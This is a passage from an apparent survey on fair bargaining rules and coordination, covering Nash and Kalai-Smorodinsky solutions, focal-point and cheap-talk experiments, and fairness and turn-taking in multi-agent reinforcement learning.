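The egalitarian rule is based on the idea that neither person should gain more from cooperating than the other. Kalai studied a wider family of rules that divide gains in a fixed proportion, and characterised them partly by what happens when people bargain in stages. Suppose only the comedy is showing when Ruth and Colin make their plans, and the cinema announces the romance later. They agree on the comedy, which gives them 2 each. That agreement becomes the new disagreement point, and they keep to it because no mixture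 of the films is better for both. If the cinema had announced both films together, they would still have chosen the comedy under the egalitarian rule, but under the Nash rule they would have chosen the coin. Colin therefore benefits under the Nash rule from settling on the comedy early.

This argument depends on people being able to throw payoffs away. If only the romance were showing at first, strictly equal gains would require Ruth to throw away 3 of her 4 so that she had no more than Colin. If she kept all 4, adding the comedy later could not help Colin without making her worse off.

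People who accept equality may also disagree about what to equalise. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes an equal-loss rule, under which each person falls equally far short of their best outcome. Ruth falls short of 4 by 2 − 2p, and Colin falls short of 2 by p. These losses are equal when p is 2/3, so Ruth and Colin would see the romance two times in three. If they equalised gains instead, they would never see it.

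### Rules that ignore the units

Nash used utilities that record only a person's own choices, so their zeros and units are arbitrary. He put both zeros at the disagreement point and left the units free, then asked what bargain two highly rational people would expect to reach if they had equal bargaining skill and knew each other's tastes. His answer has to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- No waste: no available bargain is better for both.
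- Symmetry: if the options look the same from both sides, both people gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of either person's utility does not change the bargain.
- Independence: removing bargains that the two would have rejected does not change the one they accept.

Nash defended independence by arguing that if two people agree on a fair bargain from a large set, they should also be willing to consider only a smaller set that contains it. He proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions.

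Nash's example is a barter between Jack and another Bill. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so a rule that maximised the sum would leave it with Bill. The product rule gives it to Jack because this lowers Bill's gain by a seventh, from 14 to 12, but raises Jack's by a quarter, from 4 to 5.

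Any rule that meets the first three conditions has to settle the film choice with a fair coin, as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both do. Scale invariance allows us to halve Ruth's payoffs, which makes the romance worth 2, 1 and the comedy 1, 2. The two positions are now mirror images, so symmetry requires equal gains. Only a fair coin gives equal gains without waste, with 1.5 each. Doubling Ruth's payoffs again gives her 3 and leaves the other person with 1.5.

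The two rules differ in their fourth condition, where Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity. Suppose the range of Ruth's possible payoffs stays the same, but for each one Colin can now get at least as much as before, and sometimes more. Monotonicity requires that Colin not end up worse off. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that no rule with the other standard properties can satisfy both independence and monotonicity.

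Plausible examples support each condition. If we add an opera worth 6 to Ruth and 0 to Colin to the original choice, the Nash rule still recommends a fair coin toss between the films. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not, because the most Ruth could get is now 6. The coin gives her only half of that, while Colin still gets three-quarters of his best. To equalize these fractions, the rule has them see the romance four times in five, which gives Ruth 3.6 and Colin 1.2, each 60% of their best. Ruth therefore gets to see the romance more often because the opera is an option, even if they never go to it.

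Now suppose the romance is worth 4 to Ruth and 0 to Colin, the comedy is worth 0 to Ruth and 4 to Colin, and a thriller is worth 3 to each. Both rules choose the thriller. Then Colin comes to enjoy romances, and the romance is worth 2.5 to him. The product of their values is now 10 for the romance and 9 for the thriller, so the Nash rule switches to the romance. Colin gets 2.5 instead of 3 because he learned to like Ruth's films. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still chooses the thriller.

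All four rules avoid waste and treat people impartially. Stastny and colleagues compare them on the other three conditions:

| Rule | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | no | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes |
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes |

### Changing Ruth's units

If we divide Ruth's original payoffs by four, she still makes the same choices. The table shows what happens to the four rules. Its last column puts both people's payoffs on a scale from 0, for separate evenings, to 1, for each person's favourite film.

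| | Original payoffs | Ruth's divided by four | Both from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs from the romance | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Payoffs from the comedy | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 1 |
| Utilitarian | romance | comedy | tie |
| Egalitarian | comedy | romance | fair coin |
| Nash | fair coin | fair coin | fair coin |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | fair coin | fair coin | fair coin |

After the division by four, the utilitarian rule selects the comedy, which has the higher total (2.5 to 2), and the egalitarian rule selects the romance, which is better for the worse-off person because it gives each of them 1. This reverses the two rules' earlier choices, although nobody's preferences have changed.

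Whether this counts against the two rules depends on what the numbers mean. Rachmilevitch distinguishes two readings in the literature. Under one, utilities only describe each person's own choices, so adding or equating them across people makes no sense. Under the other, they are comparable quantities, such as the amount each person would pay. If Ruth's payoffs are in pounds, dividing them by four means that she would pay only a quarter as much, so the fair choice might well change.

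The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can know the right units. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that comparisons are legitimate, and draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's suggestion that the unit be the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If Ruth noticed twenty such steps between the comedy and the romance, and Colin noticed five, Ruth would have four times as much at stake. This gives the comparison something to measure, but it assumes that a barely noticeable step is worth the same in everyone, so people who notice finer differences count for more.

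Vanderschraaf (2018), in *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in which bargainers learned from repeated experience and could settle on many different divisions. Vanderschraaf concludes that they tended to settle on equal gains rather than equal shares where the two differed, and that this supports using comparisons of utility in problems of fair division. The support seems limited, because a learner that picks its best reply behaves the same if all its payoffs double, so its behaviour can't show which units are right. Vanderschraaf also notes that Harsanyi thought comparisons crucial to moral judgement but doubted that they should directly determine the solution to a bargaining problem.

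### Giving everyone the same range

The scale from 0 to 1 seems to remove the conflict. Both films and the fair coin now total 1.5, and the coin gives each person 0.75. The coin is therefore among the best choices under all four rules. Researchers use similar scaling in some simulated worlds where players earn unequal rewards.

But the rules agree because of the scale we chose. We assumed that Ruth's favourite film does her as much good as Colin's does him, and nothing in their choices shows this. According to Rachmilevitch, Harsanyi showed in 1959 that some choice of units always makes the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the units are right.

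The stipulation might seem unfair to Ruth if Colin cares little about films. Suppose the romance would be the highlight of her week, while Colin would barely notice the difference between one evening and another. If they toss a coin, Ruth is badly disappointed half the time to spare Colin a trivial disappointment.

Rachmilevitch presents scale invariance as a principle of justice that supports the opposite approach. When two people divide something, one should not get more just because the other would pay less for it. The principle is attractive when low willingness to pay reflects a small income or a habit of expecting little, but less so when Colin really does not mind. Equal ranges do have a practical advantage, because Ruth can't win more romances by multiplying all her numbers by ten.

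How much Colin's slight preference counts depends on what 0 stands for. Suppose he likes going out with Ruth but hardly minds which film they see. If 0 stands for separate evenings, the comedy is worth 1 to him and the romance 0.99, while the romance is worth 1 to Ruth and the comedy 0.5. The romance then has the higher total, 1.99 to 1.5. If 0 instead stands for the film each person likes less, Colin's scores are 1 and 0, and his preference counts as much as Ruth's. Neither scale measures how much the outing matters to him compared with how much it matters to her.

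Ruth and Colin can avoid some of this by settling several questions together. Suppose they also have to choose a restaurant. His favourite is worth 1 to Ruth and 4 to Colin, hers is worth 2 to each of them, and each person's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from the film and the meal. If they toss a coin for each decision, each can expect 4.5 on average. If Ruth chooses the film and Colin the restaurant, each gets 5. Both do better by their own measure, and nobody has to decide whether a romance matters more to Ruth than a restaurant does to Colin. The arrangement requires only that Ruth cares more about the film than the restaurant and that Colin doesn't.

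### The pianist and the trumpeter

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite put rules of this kind to work on a quarrel between neighbours. In Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), a lecture given at Cambridge, Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet in adjoining rooms. Each can hear the other. Their payoffs for an evening are:

| | Luke, pianist | Matthew, trumpeter |
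|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

Each man most wants to play alone, but would rather let the other play alone than have silence or the din of both playing at once. They can take turns, but they have to decide how many evenings each should have. It also matters that Luke prefers silence to the din, while Matthew prefers the din.

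Braithwaite needed a common unit to compare Luke's and Matthew's gains. His lecture derives one from the geometry of a parabola, which makes a point on Matthew's scale worth four-fifths of a point on Luke's. This assumes that each man would gain the same amount if he switched from the strategy that best protects his own payoff to the one that best holds down his neighbour's, while the neighbour continued to play safe. It is hard to see why either musician should accept this as a measure of how much an evening matters to him.

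Braithwaite next considers what would happen if each man used his instrument to gain an advantage over the other. In the common units, each does better relative to his neighbour by playing, whatever the neighbour does, so both play. He takes this outcome as the disagreement point and divides the evenings so that both men gain equally compared with it. If Matthew plays on a fraction z of the evenings, Luke gains 6 − 3z and Matthew gains 0.8 × (1 + 7z). These are equal when z is about 0.6, so Matthew, the trumpeter, gets about three evenings in five.

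Matthew has this advantage because he tolerates noise. If the starting point is silence instead, with the same units and the same rule, Luke gains 5 − 3z and Matthew gains 0.8 × (2 + 7z). This reverses the shares, so Luke, the pianist, gets about three evenings in five. The Nash rule can give Luke much less. Vanderschraaf calculates that it leaves him one evening in fourteen, in a version where both get nothing if they claim too much.

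The political philosopher John Rawls rejected the principle “To persons according to their threat advantage” as a way to settle what is fair (quoted in Otsuka, 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He thought a fair agreement has to be made under conditions that eliminate the bargaining advantages people accumulate in any society.

Brian Barry opens *Theories of Justice* with the case of the musicians, and contrasts justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127* recounts, Barry objected that under mutual advantage the disagreement point already decides the outcome. Impartiality requires principles that nobody, considered as a moral equal, would have reason to reject. Barry also questioned whether utility was the right thing to divide, since the musicians could divide the opportunity to play.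 Equal opportunity might give each of them half the evenings, however much he enjoys them.

The need for a lasting agreement doesn't justify Matthew's extra evenings. An agreement may not last if it leaves someone worse off than they were without it, but even under the division that favours Luke, Matthew averages about 5.8, nearly three times what he gets from the din. He would lose heavily by carrying out his threat. David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from bargaining between self-interested people, also refused to measure gains from a point where each side does its worst to the other.

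Even without threats, people can differ in how much they need an agreement. Suppose Ruth comes to enjoy seeing a romance alone, at a value of 1, while an evening apart is still worth 0 to Colin. With the original payoffs of 4, 1 and 2, 2, their gains from a shared lottery are now 1 + 2p and 2 − p. The romance's share rises from one-half to three-quarters under the Nash rule and to four-sevenths under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Under the egalitarian rule, it rises from zero to one-third. The utilitarian choice stays the same. Under the other three rules, Ruth sees more romances because she minds less about going without Colin, even though she has not threatened him.

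## Labels, messages and turns: experiments with people and learning programs

Even with a rule for a fair choice, Ruth and Colin still have to end up at the same film, often without a coin that both can see. People in this position can look for an option that stands out, tell each other what they plan to do, or take turns if the choice comes up again. Experimenters have tested all three with people, and computer scientists have tested turn-taking in learning programs.

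### An obvious place to meet

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store without an agreed place to meet. Each looks for a place that the other will probably think of too, such as the lost-and-found desk. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. The desk may be no more pleasant than anywhere else in the store, but it stands out, and both people know it.

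Schelling expected focal points to work even when tastes differ. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) imagine a couple trying to meet, where the wife prefers the travel section and the husband prefers the sports goods. Schelling's view is that both should still go to the place that stands out, since "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal".

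*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this with students. Its web appendix gives the instructions, which told each student to choose X or Y without knowing who their partner was. In one version, two students who chose the same letter got $5 each, and two who chose different letters got nothing. In the other version, matching on X paid $5 to player 1 and $6 to player 2, and matching on Y reversed these amounts. This second version is the film choice with a smaller difference between the two good outcomes, and a student who holds out for the extra dollar risks losing $5.

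In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015), 76% of students chose X, the more obvious letter, when payoffs were equal. Two students drawn at random would then match 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). When payoffs were unequal, only 33% of students in the role of player 1 chose X, compared with 61% of those in the role of player 2. The chance of a match fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected if each student had tossed a coin.

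One explanation depends on how many steps ahead people think. In the level-k model, which Crawford and colleagues use, a naive player leans towards the option with the higher payoff for themselves and follows the label only when the payoffs are equal. A more sophisticated player picks the best reply to a partner they expect to think one step less. With equal payoffs, this leads everyone towards X.

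Suppose the payoffs are $5 and $6, and a player expects the partner to go for the partner's own favourite with probability p. Conceding pays 5p on average and insisting pays 6(1 − p), so conceding is better if p is above 6/11, or about 55%. Each player should therefore do the opposite of what they expect the partner to do. Two players who think the same number of steps ahead make the same move and fail to coordinate, whether both insist or both concede. The size of the payoff difference also matters. If the payoffs were $5 and $5.10, conceding would be better whenever p was above 50.5%. A player who put p at 52% would therefore insist when the difference was a dollar but concede when it was ten cents.

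Five dollars may be too little to make people concentrate. Parravano and Poulsen had 288 students at the University of East Anglia each make a single choice between slips of paper marked A and B. A match paid £0.50, £5 or £15, and in half of the groups, matching on a player's favourite paid that player a fifth more. The table gives the chance that two players from the same group would match.

| Payoff for a match | Equal payoffs | Favourite worth a fifth more |
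|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| £5 | 72% | 50% |
| £15 | 96% | 50% |

Raising the stakes to £15 made the label almost perfectly reliable when payoffs were equal but had no effect when they were unequal. With unequal payoffs of £5 and £6, only 42% of the students who preferred A chose it. Their choices looked random, so holding out for their favourites does not explain why they failed to coordinate. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that when payoffs differ, people either stop noticing the label or stop trusting the other player to act on it.

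A more striking label can restore some of the coordination that is lost when players' tastes are opposed. Rojo Arjona and colleagues showed 210 students pies cut into 2, 3, 7 or 11 slices, one red and the rest white. Two players earned money if they picked the same slice, and the players' payoffs for one slice were the reverse of those for all the others. The red slice stands out more among ten white ones than next to a single white one. With the 11-slice pie, students chose red about 20% more often than with the 2-slice pie, even in games that paid one player 15 and the other 6. They still chose red less often when their tastes were opposed. When the slices also differed in how unequal the payoffs were or in their total, as the films do when Ruth and Colin have unequal stakes, the extra white slices made no difference in most games.

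In a second experiment, 98 students saw all four pies. They chose red more often than the first group in almost every game, even when the pie had only two slices. The researchers think the students learned to use red as a meeting point on the large pies and then applied the idea to the small ones.

A label has to stand out to both people in the same way, and each has to trust the other to follow it. Ruth and Colin might both think of going to the nearer cinema, but this fails if Ruth takes that to mean nearer to her flat and Colin takes it to mean nearer to his office. Even a perfect label favours one of them. If it points to the romance, Ruth gets her favourite film every time they rely on it.

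### One speaker or two

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and does not bind the sender. Cheap talk should work well in the film choice. Charness (2000) explains in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that the sender has no reason to deceive anyone in this game. If Ruth is not going to the romance, she does not want Colin to believe that she is.

*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) compared four conditions in a single-round version of the game. Players sent no messages, one player announced a plan, or both announced plans at the same time, either once or in three successive rounds. Any communication helped, and pairs coordinated best when only one player could send a message. When both could, three rounds of announcements worked better than one, but conflict remained.

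If only one of them announces a choice, the other does best to go along, so they will choose the same thing. If both announce at once, Ruth will probably say "romance" and Colin "comedy", and neither will learn anything new.

We can work out how much two-way talk should help Ruth and Colin. Suppose they go to the same film if their announcements match, and otherwise fall back on randomising separately, which gives each an expected payoff of 1.2. Let r be the probability that each announces their own favourite. Ruth then expects 3(1 − r) + 1.2r from announcing the romance and 2r + 1.2(1 − r) from announcing the comedy. She is willing to do either only if these are equal, which makes r equal to 9/13, or about 69%. Repeating the calculation for further rounds, with each clash leading to another round of announcements, gives these results:

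| Messages | Chance of meeting | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 1.20 each |
| Both speak, one round | 70% | 1.75 each |
| Both speak, two rounds | 78% | 1.96 each |
| Both speak, three rounds | 80% | just under 2 each |
| One speaks | 100% | 3 for the speaker, 2 for the listener |

The order is the same as in the experiment. Extra rounds help less and less because they also give Ruth and Colin a reason to hold out. With three rounds ahead of them, each begins by announcing their own favourite 96% of the time. However many rounds they add, neither can expect more than 2, the payoff the listener is certain to get when only one of them speaks. Colin therefore loses nothing by keeping quiet and letting Ruth decide, though he might feel that he does.

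When the obstacle is a lack of trust, messages from both players can help more than messages from one. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues also studied a game resembling a Stag Hunt in *Communication in Coordination Games*. Charness reports that in the second half of the 22 rounds, pairs reached the outcome both players prefer in 0% of games without messages, 53% with one sender and 90% with two. Each player wants reassurance from the other, and they agree on which outcome is best.

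One message may be enough to build this trust, though. In Charness's experiments in Barcelona, pairs with one sender reached the best outcome in 86% of Stag Hunt games, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. This kind of message works when senders want to keep their word once the other player believes them. It didn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where senders gain more by breaking their word. They promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 games.

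Besides announcing a plan, people can say how strongly they feel, which allows the person who cares less to give way. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which each player got 1 from meeting at their own favourite and either 0.9 or 0.65 from meeting at the other player's. Only the player knew which of the two values applied to them. Before choosing, either one randomly selected player or both could report this value, truthfully or not.

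A selfish sender should always claim 0.65, to make the listener give way, but in practice about 80% of reports were true. Average payoffs were highest with one sender, lower with two, and lowest with no messages.

One honest report is enough for the players to always meet. If the sender reports 0.9, both go to the listener's favourite, and if the sender reports 0.65, both go to the sender's. No other choice would give a higher total, whatever the listener's value is. With the probabilities in the experiment, players would average about 0.9 each. When both report honestly and their reports differ, the one with the higher value can give way. But if both report the same value, neither has a reason to give way. In the equilibrium the researchers calculate, such pairs miss each other about half the time, and the average payoff is 0.67.

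A message settles the choice only if the other person yields, so whoever gets to speak has an advantage. Choosing the speaker at random gives Ruth and Colin an equal chance of that advantage, but it requires a random draw that both accept. If they choose a film every week, they can instead take turns speaking, which amounts to taking turns choosing the film.

### Watching the other person move

Researchers study turn-taking in the laboratory with a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two players each choose one of two options, and they want to avoid each other. If they choose the same option, both get 0. If they choose different options, the player with the better one gets 3 and the other gets 2.

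Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) describe this in *The Coordination Gap* as the Battle of the Sexes with its incentives inverted. The exes want the same thing and cannot share it, whereas Ruth and Colin have to share one thing despite wanting different ones. The two games are still the same once we rename the moves. If "insist" means taking the better option and "concede" means taking the worse one, the payoffs match those in Ruth and Colin's insist and concede table.

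In 2016, Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone published an experiment in which pairs of people played this game repeatedly. It had two versions, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues. In the "ballistic" version, both players chose at the same moment and then saw the result. In the "dynamic" version, they moved across a space towards the option they wanted, and each could watch the other approach before either was committed. Turn-taking was much more common in the dynamic version, where some pairs came to alternate almost perfectly.

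Movement lets the players communicate. In the ballistic version, a player who wants to offer the other a turn can only choose the worse option and hope the other chooses the better one. If both choose the worse option, they get nothing, and neither can tell whether the other was being generous or made a mistake. In the dynamic version, a player who heads for the worse option shows this early, so the other can take the better one. If both head for the better option, one can still turn aside before they collide. A player who turned aside last time can also head for the better option at once, which suggests that it is now their turn.

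After a few such exchanges, players no longer have to negotiate. Each gives way on alternate rounds because they expect the other to do the same. Social scientists call this a convention, meaning that people follow it because others do and that a different pattern would also have worked. For example, the pair would collect just as much in total if the same player took the better option every round.

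Equal turns lead to equal payoffs only if the turns are worth the same. In the game with unequal stakes, strict alternation gives Ruth an average of 3 and Colin 1.5, just as a fair coin does. Timing can also matter, for example if Ruth's turns fall on ordinary evenings and one of Colin's falls on his birthday. People who meet only once cannot alternate, and when two people may stop meeting at any time, the one who concedes first risks never getting a turn.

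### Good scores without turns

Researchers who train programs to play such games need a way to measure turn-taking. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the usual scores cannot detect it. One is efficiency, the total reward as a share of the most that the group could have earned. Another is a fairness ratio, which divides the number of wins of the least successful player by that of the most successful. Because a single player without a win reduces this ratio to zero, researchers often calculate it only over players who have won at least once, which leaves out anyone who never wins.

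Neither score depends on the order of events, either. Suppose two players, A and B, compete for one prize in each of eight rounds, and exactly one of them wins each time. The last two columns of the table give two of the researchers' proposed alternation measures.

| Winner in each round | Efficiency | Fairness | CALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A A B B A A B B | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
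| A A A A B B B B | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| A A A A A A A A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Efficiency and fairness are perfect in every row, even when B never wins. The two middle rows divide the prizes equally by the end, but the order still matters, partly because games can stop early. After four rounds, strict alternation leaves the players level, while under the third pattern A has won every prize.

The alternation measures compare play with a standard called Perfect Alternation, in which each of n players wins exactly once in any n consecutive rounds. Each measure is the average of scores between 0 and 1, one for every run of n consecutive rounds. The runs overlap, so with two players they are rounds 1 and 2, rounds 2 and 3, and so on.

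Several players can reach the prize at once, so a run has to record arrivals as well as wins. Let f be the number of different players who reach the prize at least once during the run, and t the total number of arrivals. Let w be the number of rounds with a single winner, and g the number of players who win alone exactly once. The main measures are:

- FALT = f/t, the most lenient, which falls when the same players keep arriving.
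- EALT = wf/n², which rewards rounds with a single winner and a variety of players.
- AALT = g/t, the strictest, which credits only players who win alone exactly once.
- CALT = (f/t)² × m/(n(n − 1)), where m adds up, over the rounds in the run, how many players did not reach the prize. It penalises both repeated winners and ties.

Squaring FALT and EALT gives two more measures, for a total of six. As an example of CALT, suppose A wins twice in a run. Only A arrives, twice, so f/t is 1/2. One player stays away in each round, so m is 2 and the last fraction is 1. The score is therefore 1/4, as in the bottom row of the table.

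### Programs that did worse than chance

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested these measures in a game about bear cubs and a jar of honey. Each cub is a learning program that starts two steps from the jar and decides at each step whether to move or stay. A cub that reaches the jar alone gets a reward of 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed reward, and if all arrive together, none gets anything. The round then ends and all the cubs return to the start.

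The programs used Q-learning, a method that uses past rewards to estimate the value of each action in each situation and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Some programs received only every player's current position, while others also received the winner of the previous round. The researchers trained groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 programs for between 1,000 and about 385,000 rounds and compared them with players that moved at random.

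The usual scores mean little here, because even two random players had an efficiency of 0.82 and a fairness ratio of 0.97. Their CALT was only 0.49, close to the chance level of 0.48 that the researchers derived from probability theory. The next table compares the CALT of random players with that of trained programs that remembered the last winner.

| Players | Random play | Trained programs | Difference |
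|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | −34% |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | −60% |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | −74% |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | −68% |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | −57% |

Training made turn-taking worse than chance in groups of every size. The other measures showed the same pattern, apart from a slight improvement on squared EALT for ten programs with memory. Ten trained programs alternated about as well as a group in which two members took perfect turns and the other eight never reached the jar. The usual scores barely reflected this poor turn-taking. For example, five programs had a CALT of 0.06, but the ratio of their lowest to highest total reward was 0.96.

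CALT rose early in training, when the programs still made many random moves that spread the wins around by chance, and fell as the programs settled into habits. A program that gives way loses a reward now and gains only if the others give way to it several rounds later. Q-learning has difficulty finding this connection, and the other programs are also changing their behaviour in the meantime.

The programs that saw only positions seem unable to have learned to rotate, although according to the paper both kinds could in principle have done so. Every round starts from the same positions, so once the programs stop experimenting and follow fixed rules, they make the same moves and get the same result each time. The programs with memory could have learned to rotate, since knowing the last winner is enough for a rotation in which B follows A, C follows B, and A follows C.

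These results come from one game and one set of learning settings. A version with a neural network did no better in a trial with three players. Giving way is also worse for a player here than in the Battle of the Exes, because the loser gets 0 instead of 2. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that in 2018 Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla got other programs to alternate in the Battle of the Exes, in the version with visible movement, by making them weigh losses more heavily.

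### A program that chooses the leader

If programs do not learn to take turns, a designer can add a mechanism that assigns them. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) does this in games where one player, the leader, moves first and the others respond. In the film choice, moving first is an advantage, as is speaking first.

Their mediator is another learning program, with no control over what the players do except that it selects the leader. It aims to make the total reward of the worst-off player as high as possible. At each step, the process is as follows:

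1. The mediator observes the state of the game and how much each player has earned so far.
2. For each possible leader, it estimates the total that every player would end up with, adding past rewards to expected future ones.
3. It finds the lowest of these totals for each possible leader, and selects the leader for whom this lowest total is highest.
4. The leader acts, the other players give the reply that pays them most at once, and everyone collects their rewards.

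Suppose Ruth and Colin have two evenings and Ruth led on the first, so she has 3 and Colin has 2. If she leads again, they end with 6 and 4. If Colin leads, they end with 5 each. The mediator selects Colin because the lower total is then 5 rather than 4.

In this game the mediator does no more than a rota would, but it can do better when the leader has the option to compromise. In the researchers' version of Chicken, a leader who drives straight gets 7 and leaves the follower 2, while a leader who brakes gives both players 6. Over four steps, two players who take turns leading and always drive straight get 18 each, while two who always brake get 24 each. A rota gives a selfish leader no reason to brake, because their next turn comes anyway. Under the mediator, a leader who takes 7 is less likely to lead again because they are now ahead, so selfish players learn to brake in order to keep leading.

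This incentive disappears in the last step, when no future turn is at stake. To test the effect, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi used a simple mediator that selected player A unless A had earned more than player B. Player A learned to brake in the first three steps and drive straight in the fourth, which leaves a follower with 20 instead of 24. They solved this by letting the mediator threaten to transfer reward from one player to another after the last step, and cancel the transfer if the leader behaves well. Player A then braked in all four steps.

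The experiments compared the full system with a permanent leader, a strict rota, a vote on who should lead, and two mediators with weaker incentives. In Chicken, the full system achieved the best possible return for the worst-off player, with both two and four players. It came close in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperation by the leader gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, and defection gives the leader 3 and the follower −2. With two players and four steps, the best possible return for the worse-off player is 6, which requires both to cooperate when they lead and to lead equally often. A permanent leader who always defected would leave the other player with −8.

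Voting gave erratic results because selfish players often could not agree on a leader. If each player wants to lead, choosing a leader by vote poses the same problem as the film choice.

In another test, two programs with different tastes moved around a grid and collected up to two items together. Red items were worth 5 to the first program and 1 to the second, blue items were worth 1 and 5, and green items were worth 4 to each. Two green items were therefore worth 8 to each program, while one red and one blue were worth 6 to each. When all three colours were present, only the full system consistently led the programs to collect green items.

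Green items also have the highest total, 8 against 6, and so does braking in Chicken, so the tests do not show what happens when helping the worse-off player lowers the total. The mediator also might not work for Ruth and Colin. They would have to accept its choice of leader, and its final threat works only if it can move payoffs from one person to the other. A designer can move reward between programs, but nobody can transfer Ruth's enjoyment of a romance to Colin.

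The question of which fairness rule to use also comes up again when the stakes are unequal. A mediator that protects the worse-off person follows the egalitarian rule, so it would have Ruth and Colin see the comedy every week. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi note that a designer can give the mediator a different aim, such as maximising the product of the players' returns, as the Nash rule does.

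## Shared resources when players earn unequal rewards

A designer can build fairness into the programs themselves, instead of adding a mediator, by reducing each one's reward when its earnings differ too much from the others'. Researchers have mostly tried this in shared-resource games, where several programs pick apples from one orchard and all do badly if they pick too many. The usual methods assume an apple is worth the same to every program. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir and colleagues let some programs earn three times as much per apple as others, and found that methods meant to encourage cooperation could then discourage it.

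### Envy and guilt

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of inequity aversion, in which people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave this preference to learning programs. At each step, program i learns from an adjusted reward:

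uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the reward the program has just earned, N is the number of players, and e is a player's recent earnings. The first sum counts only players who have recently earned more than program i, so α measures something like envy, and the second counts only those who have earned less, so β measures something like guilt.

The program compares players' recent earnings rather than their rewards at a single step, because players pick apples at different moments and whoever had just picked one would look rich. At each step, it multiplies a player's previous total by a number slightly below 1 and adds the new reward. With the settings Demir and colleagues use, a reward counts for half as much after six steps.

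Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five programs in two worlds. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and not at all where none are left. Players can fine each other, which takes 1 reward from the player imposing the fine and 50 from the target. Envious programs fined those that harvested too much, and one envious program in a group was enough to keep the orchard producing apples, although the fines wasted a great deal of reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Envy didn't help there but guilt did, and in groups of five guilty programs, two regularly did the cleaning.

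Both enforcement methods rely on a gap in earnings being a sign of defection. This is reasonable when all players have the same abilities and earn the same reward per apple, because a player then gets far ahead mainly by overharvesting or by leaving the cleaning to others. But the formula contains only earnings, so it penalises a gap the same way whatever caused it.

In another test, Hughes and colleagues put two programs in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer program could press a button that removed the apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Envious programs pressed it, although they gained no apples and the neighbour had done nothing wrong. Inequity aversion is still a common standard of comparison, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026).

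### A target angle

The second method that Demir and colleagues test comes from social psychology. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the division of rewards between a player and the rest of the group as an angle:

θᵢ = arctan(average earnings of the others / own earnings)

The angle is 0° if the player gets everything, 45° if the player earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. A program's social value orientation is the angle it aims for, and the program loses reward in proportion to its distance from that target:

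uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − θᵢ|

The weight w determines how much the target matters. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 programs, which played in groups of five. In a version of Harvest, populations in which every program aimed for 90° collected about 1,550 in total, compared with 590 for selfish populations. But a few programs received most of the reward, because most of the others left the apples for them to eat. In Cleanup, populations with varied targets averaging 75° collected about 1,940 in total, compared with 560 for uniformly altruistic populations, and the reward was distributed much more equally.

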